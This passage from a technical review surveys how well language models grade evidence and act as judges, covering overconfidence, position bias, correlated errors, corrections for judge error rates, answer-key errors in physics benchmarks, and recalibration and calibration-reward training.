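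There are fewer tests on GRADE, and many of them involve classifiers built for the task. The scoping review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes one classifier with an F1 score of 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency between studies. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* reports that the GRADE working group is developing its own automated tool, GRADErater, which will apply decision rules.

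General language models have done badly on related tasks. Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind published reviews. The models, which are now old, gave overconfident answers, and unlike the experts, none of them was sceptical of low-quality findings.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested how well 22 open-weight models could grade the evidence behind short medical claims on a four-level scale like GRADE's. Their median accuracy was 22%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A linear probe on the models' activations typically reached 47%, but always answering "low" would have scored 49%, because 49% of the test claims had that grade. The probes could still partly distinguish between grades, with a median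 AUROC of 0.72.

The models in this test saw only the claim, not the studies behind it. About 96% of the grades came from an automated quality score for a single trial, not from a GRADE panel. The result therefore shows that models can't tell from one sentence how good a trial was, which a person couldn't do either. It shows little about how well models appraise studies they have read.

### SoundnessBench

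In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot a flawed study before anyone runs it. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound, having excluded papers with middling scores.

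With a standard prompt, twelve models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals. A stricter prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. This cut the approval rate for unsound proposals to 19.9%, but it also cut the rate for sound proposals from 91.8% to 36.2%.

| | Unsound rejected, standard | Sound approved, standard | Unsound rejected, strict | Sound approved, strict |
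|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26% | 92% | 80% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 97% | 72% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 99% | 39% | 76% |

The average of the two success rates was 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. With the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's average rose from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

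The conference reviewers had seen the results, so they may have marked down plans that looked reasonable beforehand. To check this, twelve researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so there is no noise ceiling to compare the models with.

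The models notice gross errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Its false approvals are therefore more likely to involve subtler flaws.

Models were too lenient on these proposals and mostly too strict with RoB 2, so users can't fix both with one instruction such as "be more critical". A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how close the decision was. If a model gave a probability that the proposal was sound, a user could choose how cautious to be without rewriting the prompt.

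### What a calibration test needs

Most of these studies measure agreement, not calibration, because a grade such as "some concerns" doesn't on its own show how sure the model is. In a calibration test, the model would give a probability for each grade.

An analyst could then score the answers with the ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors at each cut-off between grades:

ranked probability score = Σ (F_k − O_k)²

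Here F_k is the stated probability that the grade is k or lower, and O_k is 1 if the true grade is k or lower and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out the highest grade because every case has that grade or a lower one. Suppose a model gives a trial a 0.6 probability of low risk, 0.3 of some concerns and 0.1 of high risk.

| Cut-off | Stated probability | Error if "low" | Error if "some" | Error if "high" |
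|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Low or some | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Total | | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1.17 |

Lower scores are better, and the score is highest when the truth is furthest from the model's best guess. Each row is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, so the expected total, given the model's beliefs, is lowest when the model reports those beliefs accurately. Some papers divide the total by the number of cut-offs, which would halve these figures.

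An analyst can check calibration alone by drawing a reliability diagram for each cut-off. One diagram, for example, compares the stated chance of "low or some" with how often reviewers gave one of those ratings.

On the 50 trials that o3 rated, complete certainty would have scored worse than giving every trial the same forecast. If o3 had put 100% on each grade it gave, its score for a trial would be the number of grades by which it missed the panel's grade, an average of 0.62 (lower is better). Giving every trial the panel's overall shares (30% low, 48% some concerns, 22% high) would score 0.38.

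An analyst could also replace each o3 rating with how often the panel gave each rating to the trials o3 rated that way. When o3 rated a trial "high", the panel rated it high 29% of the time, some concerns 59% and low 12%. If the analyst calculates these frequencies for each trial using only the other 49, this method scores 0.39, while base rates calculated in the same way score 0.40. In this small sample, o3's rating was almost no help in predicting the panel's for someone who already knew the base rates.

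### Tests against outcomes

Reviewers' ratings are opinions. Whether a study replicates depends partly on luck, but it doesn't depend on anyone's standards.

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* provides a demanding baseline for predicting whether a study will replicate. A simple formula that uses only the original study's test statistics had a Brier score of 0.216 across several replication projects, slightly better than the 0.220 of prediction markets on the same studies. A model that reads the whole paper would have to beat the formula to show that the reading helped. The automated systems in the first round of the Center for Open Science's challenge had worse scores than the formula, though on different claims.

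Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used older models to simulate the participants in 14 behavioural studies, nine of which had replicated. They checked whether the simulated answers supported each study's original finding. The best F1 score was 77%. If that score counts successful replications as positives, predicting that every study would replicate would have scored 78%.

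Models can also rerun the analysis on a study's original data. This tests whether the finding is reproducible, not whether it would replicate with new participants. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) did this for 180 published studies. Among the 169 that gave a usable estimate, the model reached the original conclusion in 80% and came close to the original effect size in 24%.

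*SciPredict* (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences and to rate how feasible it was to predict each result. The experts correctly predicted 80% of the results they considered feasible to predict and 5% of those they considered infeasible. The models' ratings were poor indicators of which of their predictions were correct.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had models predict which of two research ideas would do better. Before training on this task, their Brier scores were about 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Training lowered them to between 0.16 and 0.21, but the model with the best overall calibration had an expected calibration error of about 15 percentage points.

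*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) separates calibration from discrimination, using forecasts with known outcomes from three areas of biology. After the team rescaled the probabilities to fit past outcomes, the language model Qwen3 had a resolution, which measures discrimination, of 0.021 without reasoning and 0.036 with it, compared with 0.080 for a classifier. Rescaling changed resolution by at most 0.004 for any system, so Qwen3's main weakness was trouble telling which findings would hold up.

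## What goes wrong when a model does the grading?

Model judges are often overconfident. Their mistakes also distort the measured accuracy and calibration of the models they grade.

### How overconfident are judges?

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses to questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. The judge has to pick the correct response in each pair, where the other is subtly wrong. The study measured stated confidence, agreement among ten samples and token probability.

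The table gives results for stated confidence. The models are old, but the pattern is informative.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 points | 89% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 12 points | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 points | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 points | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 points | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 27% | 57 points | 84% |
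| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 74 points | 95% |

If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). For 13 of the 14 models, this sum was between 82% and 95%, while accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. The weak judges therefore seem to have stated about the same confidence as the strong ones. The strong judges were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often.

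Six of the models were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Researchers often show a judge each pair in both orders and count it as wrong unless it picks the correct response twice. If this study did so, a judge that guessed would be counted as right only 25% of the time, and one that always picked the first response would never be counted as right. Some of the measured overconfidence would then come from this scoring rule, since a judge that is accurately 60% confident in each verdict is less than 60% likely to be right in both orders.

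The other two confidence measures were not consistently better than stated confidence. GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 39 points for stated confidence, 47 for agreement among samples and 45 for token probability. For Mistral Nemo, the figures were 74, 69 and 65.

Models are also overconfident when they grade students' work. Across the seven models and three sets of answers that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested, stated confidence had an average expected calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five samples and 0.235 for token probabilities. Agreement did badly because all five samples matched in 89.5% of cases. This put the average confidence based on agreement at about 97%, while the majority verdict was right about 74% of the time.

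The models' stated confidence was less useful than a single fixed number. On one set of short science answers, the larger models' stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.183, where lower is better. Giving every verdict a confidence of 78%, the models' average accuracy, would have scored 0.170. Using the average accuracy would also have scored better on the other two sets. A school would need some answers with known grades to find that average, but it would also need them to judge how far to trust the stated confidence.

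### Position, length and authorship

A judge may prefer a response for reasons unrelated to its quality. Position bias is a preference for the response shown first, or for the one shown second. Length bias is a preference for the longer response, and self-preference is a preference for the judge's own text.

Reversing the order of each pair tests for position bias. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders.

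| The judge picks | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same response both times | 70 |
| Whichever response comes first, both times | 25 |
| Whichever response comes second, both times | 5 |

An unbiased judge may still change its verdict by chance, but then the last two rows would be about equal. A split of 25 to 5 shows a bias towards the first position, while 15 to 15 would show only inconsistency. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders removes most of the bias. If a judge gives response A 80% when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 65%.

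The same test works for multiple-choice questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini chose option D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was placed there, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions in the original order. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, but the intervals overlap because there were so few questions. Mini gave the same answer in every order on only 35% of the questions.

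Swapping the order of the responses can't reveal length bias or self-preference, because it doesn't change how long each response is or which model wrote it. A researcher can test for length bias by padding a response and checking whether the verdict changes. Self-preference is harder to establish, because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right. A researcher can test for it by checking whether the judge favours its own answers more than human experts do on the same pairs.

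Ding cites research from 2023 and 2024 that found model judges favour their own answers, but this self-preference may matter little when a judge only has to compare an answer with a reference answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two judges, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B, labelled 1,770 results that a strict text-matching program had also labelled. They agreed with the program about 96% of the time, and leaving out each judge's own answers did not change its kappa (agreement corrected for chance). This is weak evidence about essays and arguments, where a judge has no reference answer and style can influence it more.

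### Agreement is not accuracy

Many evaluation systems ask several judges, or take several samples from one judge, and trust a verdict when they agree. This works well if the judges make mistakes independently. If three such judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and wrong in 0.8%, so 98.5% of their unanimous verdicts are correct.

Now suppose that all three judges get the same 15% of cases wrong, make their other mistakes independently, and are each still right 80% of the time overall. They now agree in 86% of cases instead of 52%, but only about 83% of their unanimous verdicts are correct. The shared mistakes make the panel look more reliable because the judges agree more often, but a unanimous verdict is now weaker evidence that the answer is right.

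Ding measured how often a model's majority answer is wrong even though its samples agree. In the main study, 53 participants from a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%). GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 Mini did but was right slightly less often. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, but only weakly. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with no more errors.

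Adding a judge from another company may not solve the problem, because the two judges can make the same mistakes. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Chance would have produced about five matches (31%), given how often each model picked each letter. The result for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on only 12 questions, and the excess matches could have been due to chance.

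Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions. They varied each question, for example by rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and measured how consistent the answers were. Consistency was a useful sign of correctness, since by their counts 5.8% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Their headline result is that 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent, but that share is high largely because 90% of all answers were highly consistent.

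Checking only the inconsistent answers would have missed 60% of the errors. In 78% of those missed errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so further sampling would probably not have exposed them. The two models were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Part of that excess arises because some questions are hard for any model.

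The models in both studies answered questions rather than grading other models' answers, but a panel of judges can share mistakes in the same way. Agreement also can't be read as the probability that an answer is right, because high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 on hard science questions and 5.8% of the time for the newer models on finance questions.

### How grading errors distort the results

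When a judge decides whether another model's answers are right, it can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. Its sensitivity is now the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The share of all answers that it passes is

pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% gets a pass rate of 0.63 + 0.06 = 69%, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% gets 0.45 + 0.10 = 55%. The 69% is close to the true accuracy only because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. The measured gap between the models is 14 points, while the true gap is 20.

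The same errors distort a reliability diagram. The model in the next table is perfectly calibrated.

| Stated confidence and true rate | Rate according to the judge | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | −11 points |
| 50% | 55% | −5 points |
| 70% | 69% | +1 point |
| 95% | 86.5% | +8.5 points |
| 100% | 90% | +10 points |

The model looks overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when its confidence is low, although every probability it gives is correct. Grading errors can also hide real miscalibration. A model that gives 86.5% confidence and is right 95% of the time is underconfident, but this judge's grades would make it look perfectly calibrated.

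The table assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often at every level of confidence. If the judge is more likely to accept wrong answers when they are worded confidently, its mistakes can instead make a model look less overconfident than it is. Suppose a model is right only 75% of the time when it says 95%, and the judge passes 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones at that level of confidence. The model would appear to be right 82.5% of the time, so its overconfidence would appear to be 12.5 points instead of 20.

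### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Anyone who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the pass rate to the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the pass rate of 69%, this gives 0.49/0.7 = 70%. For the 86.5% in the reliability diagram, it gives 0.665/0.7 = 95%, and the apparent overconfidence disappears.

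To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label some of the answers it graded. A single summary score is not enough. *PaperBench*, which tests whether models can replicate machine learning research, reports an F1 score of 0.83 for its best judge against human experts' grades. F1 ignores the wrong answers that a judge correctly fails, so readers can't calculate the judge's specificity from that score alone.

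The corrected accuracy needs a wider interval than the pass rate, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − A)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + A² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here P is the pass rate, n is the number of answers the judge graded, A is the corrected accuracy, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled m₁ answers as right and m₀ as wrong.

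Suppose the judge passes 69% of 1,000 answers, and its error rates are estimated from 200 human-labelled answers, 100 right and 100 wrong. With the adjustments, the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 62% to 79%. Treating the judge's grades as correct would give an interval of 66% to 72%. Having the judge grade a million more answers would narrow the corrected interval only to about 7 points either way, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

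Those labels might have been more useful without the judge. Human labels alone, on a random 200 of the model's answers, would give an interval of about 6 points either way. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone, and a judge with these error rates does not meet their condition. The correction would still save a lot of work if one set of labels could be used for many models.

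Correcting a reliability diagram also widens its intervals. Dividing by 0.7 makes each interval about 1.4 times as wide, so each point needs about twice as many answers for the same precision, even if the error rates are known exactly. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same at every level of confidence.

### When the correction makes things worse

Reusing labels from one model's answers to correct the judge's scores for another is safe only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models' answers. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 60%. The judge passes 90% of right answers from both, but it passes 20% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. A's pass rate is 69% and B's is 74%, so the judge ranks the worse model first. Correcting both pass rates with the error rates measured on A gives 70% for A and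 77% for B, which widens B's false lead from 5 points to 7.

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the correction divides the difference between their pass rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. For any judge in between, the correction enlarges the difference but can't change which model is ahead, so if the raw scores favour the wrong model, the corrected scores will favour it by more.

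Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
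| Correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was better than Qwen at biology, but it was well behind on raw pass rates and 33 points behind after the shared correction, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but it meant dividing by Gemma's J, which was so close to zero that the interval became too wide to be useful.

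PPI++ is an alternative that starts from people's labels of the same model's answers. It then adds a fraction of the judge's pass rate on all the answers minus its pass rate on the labelled ones. Suppose people find that 66 of 100 labelled answers are right, and the judge passes 65% of those but 69% of all the answers. The labelled answers were probably a little worse than average, so with a fraction of 0.7 the estimate rises from 66% to 68.8%. For a poor judge the best fraction is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

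PPI++ was the best of these methods in Fiedler's tests, but it needs new labels for every model. It also overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, and its interval just missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them, with an interval for the difference. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the correction with shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically level.

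### When the answer key is wrong

A grader that compares answers perfectly with the answer key will still give wrong grades if the key is wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. To avoid errors by a model judge, they required answers to be numbers that are easy to check and hard to guess.

GPT-6 Astra's score at first seemed to be in the high eighties, according to an organiser quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the team then gave the model the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. The model replied that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts checked their work and found subtle errors in several solutions. According to the corrected answer key, Astra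 had solved 49 of the 50 problems.

So only one of roughly six apparent mistakes was the model's. If Astra had stated 98% confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but the original answer key would have made it look about ten points overconfident.

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of the best models most. If a tenth of the key's answers are wrong and a model's own errors never match them, a model that is always right scores 90%, a loss of ten points, while one that is right half the time scores 45%, a loss of five. As models improve, errors in the key also make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

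In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists investigated apparent failures on six physics benchmarks. On three of these, which use publicly available questions, the physicists attributed only 4 of 152 apparent failures to the model. In the other 148, the grader had marked a correct answer wrong, or the question or its reference answer was flawed.

Replacing a model judge with a fixed program doesn't guarantee better grades. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On that benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5%. After the corrections, both scored about 90%, so the 20-point gap had come from the grading.

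The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Dropping flawed questions is reasonable, but on four of the benchmarks the physicists checked only questions on which the grader had failed every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so any flawed questions that the model had passed stayed in the test. On one of these benchmarks, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47% to 79% as the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had failed all 86 dropped questions, dropping them would have raised its score to about 82% even if no grades had changed.

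GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CMT-Benchmark, a condensed matter physics test, rose from 61% to 87% after experts repaired questions and reference answers. This is stronger evidence because the repaired version still had 49 of the 50 questions and the grader stayed the same.

Chandra and colleagues also reported rechecking only apparent mistakes. This check can miss a wrong answer that matches a wrong key, but such a match is unlikely when both are long numbers. A match can easily happen on a multiple-choice question, so an audit of a multiple-choice test should include a random sample of the answers that the grader passed.

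Agreement among models can help find errors in an answer key. Ding mentions a science question for which the key gives B but all four models compared answered D. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong, and someone has to work through the question to find out which. Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled. If so, the 48% error rate for GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers is somewhat too high.

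## Can miscalibration be corrected?

People can often correct a model's miscalibration if they know the answers to some cases like the ones they will use it on. An analyst can adjust the model's stated probabilities afterwards (recalibration), or a developer can train the model to state better-calibrated ones. Both methods work much better on familiar material than on new material.

### Three ways to recalibrate

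To recalibrate a model, an analyst collects its stated probabilities for cases with known answers, fits a rule that converts them into better calibrated ones, and checks the rule on other cases. Checking the rule on the same cases would be misleading. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces stated probabilities with the frequencies observed in those cases, so it always looks perfectly calibrated on them.

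The other two common rules use log odds, defined as logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 95% has 2.94 and 5% has −2.94. The function σ turns log odds back into a probability.

| Method | Rule | What the analyst fits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(p) / T) | T | Can't move probabilities above and below 50% in the same direction |
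| Platt scaling | σ(a × logit(p) + b) | a and b | Carries over the base rate of the fitting cases |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase of observed frequencies | The height of each step | Follows chance patterns in small samples |

Suppose a judge gives 95% confidence to 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right, and 70% confidence to another 100, of which 60 are right. Dividing the log-odds of each confidence by a temperature of about 2.1 corrects both groups. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94, and 2.94 / 2.1 = 1.40, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. The same rule turns 70% into 60% and 99% into 90%. Temperatures above 1 reduce overconfidence by moving probabilities towards 50%, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it.

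Temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged and moves the probabilities above and below it in opposite directions, so it can't correct a forecaster whose probabilities are too high on both sides of 50%. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by a and adds b, can correct this because b shifts all the log odds in the same direction. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a forecast of 50% becomes 38% and one of 70% becomes 59%.

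Neither rule can adjust a stated 100%, because its log odds are infinite. The analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower number, and the choice of number affects the correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence on most of Dai and Wang's questions and was right on 79% of those. If the analyst replaces 100% with 99.9999%, lowering it to 79% takes a temperature of about 10, which would also lower 95% to 57%. Isotonic regression avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the probabilities.

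Isotonic regression needs more data than temperature scaling. If it bases a step on 20 verdicts that are each 80% likely to be right, the height of that step has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Temperature scaling fits one number to all the cases, so a few dozen cases may be enough to remove gross overconfidence.

### What recalibration cannot change

Temperature scaling never changes the order of a model's probabilities, and neither does Platt scaling if a is positive. In the example, the verdicts at 95% fall to 80% and those at 70% fall to 60%, so the first group still ranks higher. The AUROC therefore stays the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for any strictly increasing rule.

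Recalibration can remove the reliability term of a Brier score but can't raise its resolution. It greatly improved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's forecasts of cancer trials because the original forecasts already separated trials with different outcomes fairly well.

Some corrections make discrimination worse. Isotonic regression gives the same probability to some cases that used to have different ones, and a Platt slope near zero gives every case almost the same probability. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling to 24 answers at a time, about a fifth of the slopes were below 0.01.

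Anyone who acts on a confidence threshold has to convert the threshold too. A school that accepted the judge's verdicts at 95% confidence must now lower its threshold to 80% to accept the same verdicts. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, Platt scaling lowered many scores while the threshold stayed at 50%, and the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%.

### Does a correction carry over to new material?

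Afrin and Shihab tested whether corrections fitted on one task work on another. A small language model wrote 40 answers for each of eight tasks, which included school mathematics, trivia, summaries and computer code. Thirteen judges gave each answer a probability of being correct, and the main results come from the eight judges that were small open-weight models. For each pair of tasks, the researchers fitted a correction on 24 answers from the first task and tested it on 24 from the second. They used the second task's other 16 answers to see how much a few labels from that task could help.

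The table gives averages for the eight small judges. The last column is the share of tests in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

| Correction | Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, from one other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, from one other task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, from one other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, from seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
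| Platt scaling, from 16 answers on the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, from 16 answers on the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

All the corrections improved scores on average, but only temperature scaling beat the 0.25 that a judge would score by always answering 50%. These judges were so overconfident that almost any shift towards 50% helped. Temperature scaling may have done best mainly because it can only move an overconfident judge's probabilities towards 50%.

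Among the better judges, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.299 without correction. Platt scaling fitted on another task raised the average to 0.317 and made the score worse in 55% of tests, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the same task lowered it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correction from another task raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284, and the correction from the same task lowered it to 0.180. This is only one judge on eight tasks, but the result fits the pattern that corrections from another task did more harm to judges that were better to begin with.

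Platt scaling transfers poorly to new tasks partly because its fit depends on how often answers are right on the original task. If only 10% of those answers are right and the fitted slope is close to zero, it assigns every answer a confidence of about 10%. On a task where 70% of answers are right, that confidence is about 60 percentage points too low.

This suggests trusting a correction if the share of right answers is similar on both tasks, but that check worked poorly. Afrin and Shihab call the difference between these shares the accuracy gap. Its correlation with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 with answers from a second model. A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose a judge gives half the answers on each task a 25% probability of being right and the other half 75%.

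| Stated probability | Right on old task | Right on new task A | Right on new task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Half the answers are right on each of the three tasks, so the accuracy gap is zero for both new tasks. The judge's probabilities are perfect on task A and off by 50 points on task B.

A large gap can also be harmless. If the share of right answers falls from 80% to 50%, the judge may still be calibrated if its average probability falls too. If its average probability stays at 80%, the calibration error is at least 30 points.

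The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 local answers was a better predictor of its score after correction. But a user who has 16 labelled answers can use them to fit a new correction, which was more useful in these tests than any warning sign. Without further assumptions, the user needs some labels, because two tasks can look identical to someone who doesn't know the answers, even if 25% of answers are right on one and 75% on the other. Any single probability that a rule gives for both will be at least 25 points off on one of them.

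The audit had only 24 test answers per task, and its corrections might have transferred better if each had been fitted on more data. In forecasting, where the questions are more alike, part of the benefit does transfer. Alur and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from their system on each of 498 questions and got a Brier score of 0.1140. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.1071 when fitted on the other questions in the same set, and to 0.1104 when fitted on a different set of forecasting questions. Isotonic regression kept much less of its gain, scoring 0.1097 when fitted on the same set and 0.1134 when fitted on the different one.

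These averaged forecasts were too cautious, so the correction pushed them away from 50%. Multiplying the log odds by √3, a value taken from earlier research, turns 60% into 67%. This rule scored 0.1076 without any fitting, better than either method fitted on the other set.

### Training for calibration

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing or by claiming to be certain of a guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses the reward described earlier, which also subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence, and calls the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Under the usual scheme, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2, whatever confidence the model states. Under RLCR, the expected reward is −0.52 if the model states 95% and 0.04 if it states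 20%. The paper trained Qwen 2.5 7B with RLCR on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing.

| Training | ECE on similar questions | Average ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate model trained to estimate confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

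The RLCR model was almost as accurate as the conventionally trained model (62.1% against 63.0% on similar questions). The reward mattered more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Asking the conventionally trained model to do so lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without being asked.

RLCR's result was weaker on other question sets, where its ECE of 0.21 was better than the alternatives but the model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average. RLCR also had no clear advantage after training on mathematics, where the separate confidence model had the same ECE of 0.10 and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), though it requires running a second large model. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer method, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and still uses correctness minus the Brier score as its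 reward.

One obstacle is that a model can learn only from the confidence values it produces during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled answers from three models before this kind of training and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%. If a model states 95% almost every time, training can rarely reinforce a lower value such as 30%, even when that value would have received a higher reward on a hard question.

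The paper proves that the learning signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses that value. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly moved its answers among a few confidence values it used often, without learning which answers deserved less confidence.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer then gets a target that mixes the model's success rate on the question with whether that particular answer was right:

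target = 0.5 × success rate + 0.5 × correct

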